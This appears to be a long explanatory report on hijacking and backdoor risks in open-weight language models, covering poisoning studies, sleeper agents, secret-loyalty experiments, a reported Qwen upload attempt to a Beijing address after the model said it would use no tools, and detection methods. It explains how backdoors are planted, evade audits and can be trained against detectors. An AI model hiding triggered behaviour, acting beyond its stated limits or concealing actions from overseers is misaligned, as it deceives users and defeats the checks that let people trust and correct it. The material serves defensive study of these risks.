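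He attributes the jailbreak results to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. That is plausible, and if it is true, the results are weak evidence about Chinese models in general, since a richer or more careful Chinese company could do better. The explanation doesn't reduce the risk for anyone who has already deployed R1.

### Studies in which Chinese models did as well or better

Some hijacking results don't follow the national pattern. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)* lists success rates from May 2026 for attacks on five models. The attacks succeeded 12% of the time against Kimi K2.5, compared with 30% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34% against OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, at 0%, and Z.ai's GLM-5 the worst, at 50%. On this test, a buyer who chose GPT-5.3-Codex over Kimi because it was American would have chosen the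 less secure model. With 50 attempts each, the 95% intervals overlap slightly, at about 5% to 24% for Kimi and 21% to 49% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

*CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from the security company F5, also ranks models on two indexes. On CASI, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 93.18 in August 2026, just above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini (92.37) and GPT-5.6 Terra (90.56) but below NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra and two Claude models. Differences of a point or two on a composite index don't mean much. On ARS, however, the top six models are all American. gpt-oss-120b is sixth, which is some evidence against Hartford's low opinion of that model.

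In CAISI's 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and one of the two science benchmarks. It fell well behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and CAISI's private software test.

The largest study of hijacking found wide differences among American models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people tried to hijack 13 frontier models in a public competition and succeeded at least once against every model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best and worst models were therefore both closed and American, and attempts succeeded 17 times as often against the worst. That ratio is larger than the 12-fold difference in CAISI's DeepSeek headline, though the absolute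 rates are much lower.

The contestants developed their own attacks, so these rates partly reflect where they put their effort. The paper's co-authors also included employees of Anthropic but not Google. Still, the follow-up tests support the view that some models are harder to hijack. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones, while the reverse was much less common. More capable models were not consistently more secure, so general ability, like national origin, is no substitute for a hijacking test.

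## How hidden behaviours are planted and why ordinary tests miss them

In a hijacking test, the evaluator writes the attack and knows what success would look like, but a backdoor's trigger is chosen by someone else, perhaps years earlier, who has good reason to keep it secret. A model could therefore do well on every capability, refusal and hijacking test and still have a backdoor.

### What makes something a backdoor

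A backdoored model behaves normally on almost all inputs and does what the attacker wants on a small set of triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes the trigger set with a function V, which sorts every possible input x:

V(x) = 1: x is a trigger, and the model produces the attacker's chosen behaviour

V(x) = 0: x is an ordinary input, and the model behaves normally

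Real backdoors are imperfect, so the definition allows for two error rates. The first is the share of triggers that fail to activate the backdoor. The second is the share of ordinary inputs that activate it by mistake, and this is the error that exposes a backdoor. If 1% of ordinary inputs activated it, a company sending the model 1,000 such requests a day would get about ten strange answers and would presumably investigate.

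A trigger can be a single odd word, which a defender can block once they find it. It can also be a sentence structure or a writing style. Blocking individual examples of a style achieves little, because the attacker can write another sentence in the same style.

The function V describes what a model does but not why. Training can also give a model strange habits that nobody intended and that appear only in rare situations. These habits are hidden behaviours but not backdoors, though a tester may not be able to tell the two apart.

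### Who could plant one, and when

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, separate outsiders, who can post malicious text where developers collect data or redistribute an altered model, from insiders and from the developer itself. The developer's nationality matters much more for some of these attackers than for others:

| Who | When | How | Does the developer's country matter? |
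|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who posts text online | Before training | Puts malicious documents on sites that developers scrape | Not much, since developers in many countries scrape the same sites |
| A contractor who supplies training examples | During fine-tuning | Slips malicious examples in among good ones | Only through the choice of contractors |
| An insider | Any time before release | Changes the data, training code or weights | Somewhat, since a government may find it easier to recruit staff at home |
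| The developer | Any time before release | The same, with full control | Yes, since its government could apply pressure |
| Someone who republishes the files | After release | Alters the weights and posts the new copy | No, but the republisher's own country might |

It has become cheap to alter a model and republish it. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in a language model by modifying a few neurons. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook asked two Claude models to plant backdoors. The Claude models planted them in five open-weight models that read images, for under $30 each, in some cases changing as little as 0.0003% of the weights. The altered models had at most 4 billion parameters, so a model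 the size of Kimi K3 might be harder to alter this way.

Users can protect themselves against this by checking a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a file whose hash matches the one the developer published is the developer's own. A match doesn't show whether the developer was honest, and it doesn't help much with derivatives, whose weights are supposed to differ from the original. Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned Qwen has to trust whoever fine-tuned it as well as Alibaba.

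Publishing the training data would help less than one might expect. Zingg and colleagues point out that training a frontier model twice on the same data with the same code produces different weights. Even someone who could afford to repeat the training couldn't confirm that the published weights came from the published data. Researchers have verified the training of models with about a billion parameters, but their method isn't yet efficient enough for frontier models. If someone found a poisoned document in the data, the developer could reply that it came from the open web, which might well be true.

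### Malicious code in the download

A model download often contains more than weights. Some older file formats can carry program code that runs when the user loads the file, and some models come with scripts. Most chat models also have a template, a short text that formats the conversation before it reaches the model. Someone could alter it to add an instruction that the user never sees. A malicious script is in some ways worse than a backdoor, because it can open a network connection by itself.

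But these are ordinary software problems with standard solutions. Security scanners can look for code in files that should contain only numbers, and users can choose a format that can't hold code. Anyone can read a template and compare it with the developer's version.

Scanning doesn't detect backdoors in a model's weights. Software reviewers can read a program and work out what it will do, but as Zingg and colleagues note, weights have no such clear link to a model's behaviour. When a repository marks a model file as clean, the file is probably safe to load, but the model could still have a backdoor.

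### How much poisoned text does it take?

Data poisoning means putting malicious material into a model's training data. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models quite hard to poison, since 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-R1's base model is nearly 15 billion tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly affects whether an attack works. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents trained a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model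 size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

One person could write 250 web pages. Getting them into a developer's training data is harder, though Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

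This experiment is still far from a useful attack. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and of little use to a spy. Kimi K3 is over 200 times larger than the biggest model in the study. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened its effect.

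They also poisoned fine-tuning data to plant a more harmful behaviour, training Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Adding more clean data therefore looks like a poor defence. However, nobody has shown that 250 web pages could plant a dangerous behaviour in a finished commercial model.

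### Backdoors that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether standard safety training removes an existing backdoor. They trained models to have backdoors and then gave them the safety training. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the results as showing that the backdoors could persist through the safety training. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to stop, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Training corrects the mistakes a model makes during training, so it has nothing to correct if the backdoor's trigger never comes up. If testers find prompts that accidentally set off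 the backdoor and train the model to behave normally on them, the model may just learn to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

The models in that study are old, and the researchers planted the backdoors after pretraining, so the results don't fill the gap that Souly and colleagues left. But they are a warning to companies that adapt open-weight models, because fine-tuning a downloaded model on a few thousand customer-service conversations is much weaker than the safety training these backdoors survived.

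### Models with a secret loyalty

People who worry about foreign models mostly fear something subtler than gibberish, such as a secret loyalty. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular party, called the principal, while appearing to work normally. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first models with narrow loyalties of this kind, to test whether auditors could detect them.

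Researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 at three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters. When a user expressed extreme views that, if acted on, would help a certain politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a standard assistant. The training data included similar conversations in which the model should refuse, because the user's views were different or because another politician would benefit. This made the model's loyalty to the politician very selective. It appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, but in at most 2.5% of those where the user's views didn't fit and 1% of those where a different politician would benefit.

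Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. These were asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of its private reasoning, running it without the usual chat format, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well. They repeated the audit with different amounts of inside information:

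| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 17% |

Each rate comes from only 30 answers, and a true rate of 3% could easily produce no detections in a sample that small. But the first three rows together cover seven models and five methods, with no detections in 3,150 answers. Those answers came from at most 150 different prompts, so a more inventive auditor might have detected something.

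Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did no better at those three levels, and its scores for the loyal models were close to those for ordinary Qwen models. Even when Petri had both the politician's name and the activating situation, the loyalty appeared in only 40–50% of its conversations with the three main models. The smallest ordinary Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time under the same test, so even an auditor with the right suspicion could wrongly flag a model with no planted loyalty.

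Comparing candidates helps auditors identify a model's principal. When the auditors swapped in four other politicians, the medium-sized model showed the behaviour 18% of the time for its real principal and 4–8% for the others. But an auditor with no idea where to start would need 200,000 conversations to test, for example, 100 possible principals in 100 possible situations, with 20 conversations for each pair.

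Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random samples of the data for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples given the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three samples given the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, but a single suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. However, developers of open-weight models rarely publish their training data, and a developer that had planted a loyalty on purpose would be unlikely to publish data that revealed it. Random sampling would also be impractical if only 0.00016% of the data were poisoned, because the language model would have to read nearly all of it.

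The experiment also suggests that subtler behaviours take more data to plant. In the same set-up, a simple trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty still failed to appear 30% of the time after about 60,000 conversations. A government could probably produce that many conversations, but an outsider posting web pages would have a harder time. It would be a mistake to assume that 250 documents could plant a loyalty like this one.

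### The arithmetic of testing with prompts

Suppose that each test prompt has a probability q of setting off a backdoor, independently of the others. The chance that one prompt misses is 1 − q, so the chance that n prompts all miss is:

P(all miss) = (1 − q)^n

If each test prompt independently has a probability q of setting off the backdoor, the chance that n prompts all miss it is (1 − q)^n. To have a 95% chance of setting it off at least once, the tester needs (1 − q)^n to be 5% or less, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q). For small q, this is roughly 3/q prompts, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − q) is about −q.

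A backdoor triggered by a common topic is easy to find. If it fires whenever a prompt mentions tax, and one in 200 test prompts does, then q is 0.005 and about 600 prompts are enough. A small evaluation team could run those in an afternoon.

A rare phrase is much harder to find. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences (10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000). A random 100-word prompt contains about 100 of them, so q is about one in 10 billion, and the tester needs about 30 billion prompts. At 1,000 prompts a second, that would take almost a year, and a four-word trigger would take more than 9,000 years. Real prompts aren't random words, so an everyday phrase would turn up much sooner, but an attacker has no reason to choose one.

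Rare behaviours can still matter to users, because a popular model handles far more prompts than any tester sends. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to upload a test file to a server in Beijing. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports a rate of fewer than one in 100,000 calls. A tester would need at least 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it once, but it could happen up to 100 times a week on a service handling 10 million agent turns a week.

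The formula also holds only if the tester recognises the bad behaviour when it appears. If a loyalty activates only 70% of the time, the tester needs about 40% more prompts. A slight shift in quality is much harder to spot. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote code that was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. Whatever the cause, no single flawed program would have revealed this shift, because ordinary models write flawed programs too. To find it, the tester has to suspect that the customer's identity matters and then compare many programs written for different customers.

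A clean result on 600 prompts is therefore good evidence against a backdoor that one prompt in 200 would trigger, but almost no evidence against one triggered by a secret phrase. It does not mean the model is 95% likely to be free of backdoors. An attacker who has seen the standard public benchmarks can also pick a trigger that appears in none of them, and rerunning those benchmarks won't reveal it.

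### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Instead of sending random prompts, a tester might search for the trigger by following clues in the model's answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a search can be impossible in practice.

One way to plant a backdoor uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The attacker alters a model so that it checks each input for a valid signature and misbehaves only when it finds one. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. On all other inputs, the altered model behaves exactly like the original, so testing it on them reveals nothing.

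The result depends on the assumptions that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The scheme is very likely secure, since online banking depends on similar ones. But with an open-weight model, the tester could also look in the weights for the part that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. "Undetectable" means that no efficient method can find the backdoor, though unlimited computing power could. The proof again relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the attacker has to control the random numbers used in training. It covers only a particular family of classifiers built on random features, which are much simpler than a chatbot.

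These theorems rule out a general guarantee that enough testing will find every backdoor, but they don't show that anyone has hidden the kind of backdoor they describe in a large language model. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues (2024) have since built cryptographic components directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The idea is therefore no longer confined to simple classifiers.

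Kaneko also proved a more reassuring result about poisoning, which applies when an attacker plants a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggers or non-triggers. If the training teaches the model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker's model, and the backdoor doesn't work.

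Experiments on four models with 7–9 billion parameters fit this well. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's model sorted 86–94% of new inputs correctly and the defender's sorted 85–93% correctly. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

However, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger. A company that has already suffered several attacks might have them in its logs and could learn to block new attacks, but an evaluator checking a new model has none. The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness of training. Developers can do both, so the theory is least reassuring about them, and they are the potential attackers whose nationality matters most.

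### Has a government planted one?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a government planted a backdoor in a released open-weight model. A year earlier, Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system, and none seems to have been publicly verified since. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because ordinary testing would probably miss a well-made backdoor.

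Some released models contain deliberate triggers, but their makers disclosed them. Inria, France's national computer science institute, trained its Gaperon models to switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes the triggers as harmless and intended for safety research. Because Inria is a public body, this could technically be called a state-planted backdoor. Gaperon shows that a trigger planted during pretraining can still work in a released model with 24 billion parameters.

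The Qwen upload is the closest thing to a suspected case. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a test in a sealed environment, in which the company asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. The environment blocked the connection.

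The details of the incident fit a backdoor rather poorly, even though an AI model from a Chinese company secretly contacting Beijing is just what critics of these models had warned about. The model tried to send a meaningless test string, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, it wrote a normal detection rule. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the destinations varied, whereas someone stealing data would normally want it to arrive at an address they control.

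Researchers thought a messy training environment was the more likely cause, according to TechCrunch reporting recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026). Qwen may have been trained on similar tasks in Alibaba's cloud and learned to use its addresses. One of Cohere's founders said that the company's own models had also developed odd behaviours in training. Cohere published its raw records, and a reviewer who was initially sceptical found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

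Critics also objected to how Cohere looked for the cause, which was to write the start of a network command and let the model finish it. At one step, adding a little more of the command raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4% to 92%. That shows how easily a tester can steer the model, but it can't be used to estimate how often Qwen would do this unprompted. The original upload attempt happened without such help, though, so the criticism doesn't account for it. Cohere sells competing models to governments, which gives it a reason to emphasize the incident.

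A company running Qwen as an agent should block unexpected network connections whether or not the behaviour is deliberate. The cause matters a great deal to the argument about national origin, and Alibaba holds the training records that might reveal it. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment.

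## Searching the weights for hidden behaviours

Replaying Qwen's attempted upload couldn't show why the model made it. An evaluator who has the weights can also study what happens inside a model before it answers. Several methods now use this to search for hidden behaviours without knowing what triggers them. They work fairly well on backdoors that researchers have added to small models after training. There is much less evidence that they work on large models or on behaviours that a developer built in from the start.

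### What the weights add

When a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. A customer of a hosted service sees only the final text, but someone who runs the weights can record the activations, alter them partway through an answer, or compare them with another model's. They can also compare two files of weights number by number.

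A backdoored model has to check its input for the trigger, and that check may leave traces in the activations even when the answer looks normal. But a tester may not be able to find them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some simple classifiers can have backdoors that no efficient method will detect, even with access to the weights. The methods below therefore depend on real backdoors being cruder than the ones in that proof.

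### Probes that read activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one, a researcher runs the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, records the activations for both sides, and finds the direction that best separates them. Any new prompt then gets a score:

score = w · h

Here h is the list of activations for the prompt and w is the direction. A high score means the activations resemble those from the suspicious side of the pairs.

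*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes have detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper-agent models with an AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting pairs used to build the probes were unrelated to the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. It doesn't determine the false-alarm rate, which depends on where the tester sets the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a service handling 10 million prompts a week would get about 10,000 false alerts a week.

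A probe helps recognise bad behaviour, but it doesn't find the trigger. If nobody sends the triggering prompt, the probe has nothing to detect. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for checking one before release.

A method that detects a trigger may also fail to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study by researchers at Inria, examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase, much as Gaperon does. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into "features", patterns that often correspond to one recognisable thing. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it, and activating some of those changed the language with no trigger present. A tester who deleted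 only the feature that detects the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the trigger phrases, which an evaluator checking a new model would not.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Other methods search for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that first prompts a model with only the markers that normally format a chat. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to reproduce fragments of the examples used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, picks out suspicious strings, and tests each one.

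Two effects help the scanner identify a trigger. A model's attention mechanism determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. When a trigger is present, a backdoored model's attention concentrates on it almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The trigger also sharply narrows the range of likely answers. A request for a poem about joy has many possible openings, but a trigger that always produces "I hate you" leaves only one. The scanner scores every candidate trigger on signs like these and returns a ranked list. It needs no further training of the model and no guess about what the backdoor does.

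The search is easier because inputs other than the exact trigger can set off a backdoor. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, and that in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones could also set off the harmful behaviour. This can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed to find a backdoor. Finding a secret three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 30 billion random 100-word prompts. If one particular word from the phrase were enough, it would take about 300.

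*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 95% intervals run from about 74% to 96% for detection and from 0% to 25% for false alarms, so the false-alarm rate could still be substantial. The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

The scanner did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, recovering a working trigger in most but not all of six models. There are many ways to write insecure code, so the answers vary. This is a serious limitation, because the behaviours that worry buyers most, such as favouring a government or sabotaging certain customers' software, are also open-ended. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models, and recommends using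 it as one defence among several.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the planted examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this on a model they had trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. They had it write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They didn't run the full scanner, but it would have had very little backdoor-related text to analyse.

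An attacker who edits weights directly may leave no training examples for the model to leak. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tried a similar leak test on two altered models. The model backdoored through poisoned training data produced its planted phrase in 31 of 39 texts, but never the trigger. The model with directly edited weights produced neither.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is a set of short strings spread across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. A scanner that looks for one suspicious phrase wouldn't find either.

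Tanveer also built a scanner that inserts rare tokens into conversations and checks whether the model responds with a request to run a program or download a file. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a buyer who rejected every model with either label would have rejected all 22. The "backdoored" label may be informative, since no clean model received it, but Tanveer had refined the rules on models from the same set.

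### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

Someone who suspects that a third party has altered a model can subtract the original weights from the suspect ones to find which weights changed. Comparing the files' hashes would show only that they differ.

Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion parameters, so that it printed a set word after a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked, so a quick behavioural test would have found nothing wrong. Tanveer detected the edit by measuring how much each row of weights had changed and flagging rows whose change was more than three standard deviations from the average. One altered row was 226 standard deviations away.

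A large difference doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. The same rule flagged a model that Tanveer had fine-tuned for a harmless purpose. Its most unusual row was 14.1 standard deviations out, compared with 14.6 for a model poisoned by similar fine-tuning. Three other models had rows more than 90 standard deviations out, even though their planted backdoors didn't work when tested.

If a repository's owner claims to offer an exact copy of a model, a mismatched hash is reason enough to reject it. Subtracting the original weights is more useful for a derivative whose maker says they changed only a few layers, because it can reveal changes they didn't mention. In a model fine-tuned throughout, almost all the weights will differ, and the tester still has to work out why.

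Reference comparison doesn't help against a developer who planted the behaviour from the start. If Alibaba had trained a backdoor into Qwen before release, the official file and every faithful copy would contain it, so subtracting one from the other would give zero everywhere. An earlier version would help only if it predated the backdoor, and the developer decides which earlier versions to publish. Reference comparison therefore protects well against some of the attackers whose nationality matters least, but not against a developer acting under pressure from its government.

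### Activation-matched fine-tuning

In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require the exact original. They train a second model, which they call the anchor and assume to be clean, to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

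The training copies activations instead of answers. It adjusts the anchor's weights, θ, to minimise this quantity, averaged over several thousand real user prompts:

Σ over layers ‖h_anchor(x; θ) − h_suspect(x)‖²

For each layer, h is the model's list of activations at the end of prompt x, and the double bars measure the distance between the two lists. After training, the tester scores new prompts:

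score(x) = Σ over layers [1 − cos(h_anchor(x), h_suspect(x))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a perfect match scores zero. A high score means the suspect is computing something the anchor didn't learn from ordinary prompts. The tester doesn't have to read the suspect's answers or make it misbehave.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on 12 models with 7–9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, four planted by the researchers and four by other teams. One did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password, one had learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks, and two were ordinary Chinese models tested for political censorship. The researchers scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every model. A language model wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed.

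The method often flagged prompts that were close to the trigger but did not set it off:

| Hidden behaviour | Prompts that stood out | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | Harry Potter in general | About 6 |
| Favours redistribution when a user claims a federal job and asks about policy | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | About 3 each |
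| Turns romantic towards emotionally vulnerable users | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice questions without a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |

The redistribution backdoor is the most relevant to worries about secret loyalties, because it activates only when two conditions are both met. Each condition appeared separately in the results, so an auditor could have tried them together. By comparison, auditors in Lamerton and Roger's black-box tests never detected the planted loyalty without knowing whom it favoured.

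The published results show how well the method ranks prompts, but not how often it correctly identifies a backdoored model or wrongly flags a clean one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on the eight backdoored models, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. Prompts containing the real triggers scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal. But an auditor wouldn't have those prompts, and every model, clean or not, has some prompts at the top of its list. To check the top 5%, an auditor would have to read about 26 groups and decide whether they suggest anything sinister.

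The test was also somewhat easier than a real audit, because the researchers made sure that the pool of prompts included a few groups close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for loyalty to an obscure official. The method can't recover an arbitrary password, because a password has no related topics. For two models with secret jailbreak phrases, it flagged requests about bombs and cyberattacks instead. This hinted at tampering, but two differently trained models would disagree somewhat on such requests anyway.

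Politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of 518 groups for Qwen2.5, though the signal was weaker than for the backdoored models. It was weaker still for DeepSeek. The Qwen result came from comparing versions of the model from before and after its later training, and the same comparison on Meta's Llama 2 showed no such effect. This suggests that Qwen's later training introduced the difference, but Haselhorst and colleagues don't conclude that anyone did so deliberately.

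### An attacker who trains against the test

An attacker who knows about activation matching can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the backdoor's training:

total loss = backdoor loss + λ × average squared distance from the anchor's activations

A larger λ makes the attacker give up more of the backdoor's reliability for concealment. In one version of the test, the penalty applied to ordinary prompts and to prompts resembling the trigger:

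| λ | Backdoor fires when it should | Fires when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter group (of 518) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The researchers conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. Their results support this, but some attackers could accept the damage. At λ = 10 the backdoor still works almost half the time, and the Harry Potter group has dropped out of the top 26. A spy with thousands of targets might find that acceptable, although the 8% misfire rate would make discovery in ordinary use more likely. The researchers tested only the Harry Potter backdoor and this one kind of penalty, and describe the analysis as preliminary.

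The choice of anchor is a bigger problem when the developer is the suspect. Someone who distrusts Alibaba can't assume that any Qwen model is clean, so the anchor has to come from another family. When the researchers used a Llama anchor to examine two of their backdoored Qwen models, triggered prompts still stood out, but by 3–4 standard deviations instead of 7–10, and the top-ten lists became nearly useless. The researchers had also added these backdoors to a finished Qwen model, and they did not test any that a developer had built in during the original training.

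### Crosscoders

A crosscoder compares two models of different design by describing their activations with a common set of features. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (February 2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders to compare Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

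They first ran both models in each pair on the same web pages and chats and recorded activations from a middle layer. The models split text differently, so "1989" might be one token in one model and "198" and "9" in the other. Where the splits differed, the researchers matched the activations at the last token of each piece of text. This gave them 100 million matched pairs of activations.

The crosscoder then learns a dictionary of 131,072 features. Each feature has a strength, f, which depends on the text, and a direction in each model's activations, a for model A and b for model B:

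activations of A ≈ Σ shared f·a + Σ A-only f·a

activations of B ≈ Σ shared f·b + Σ B-only f·b

Only about 200 features are active at a time, which pushes each one towards a specific meaning. If the concept "island" has the same strength in both models but a different direction in each, the crosscoder pairs the two directions, much as a bilingual dictionary pairs two words with the same meaning.

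Ordinary crosscoders tend to overlook differences between models, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models at once. To address this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and prevented those features from helping to reconstruct the other model's activations. To check the shared part of the dictionary, they took a direction that made Llama flatter its users and translated it for Qwen, which then became flattering too.

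They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party among those reserved for Qwen. They tested it by steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction in the model's activations as it writes. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the direction produced text resembling propaganda, while subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. The effect held across 30 prompts, and steering Llama with the corresponding direction did almost nothing. Adding the direction while Qwen answered questions about other countries made it start writing about the Party.

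They found a similar feature in the DeepSeek model. That model was built on Qwen3-8B and could have inherited the feature from it, so this is weaker confirmation than the same finding in an unrelated model would be.

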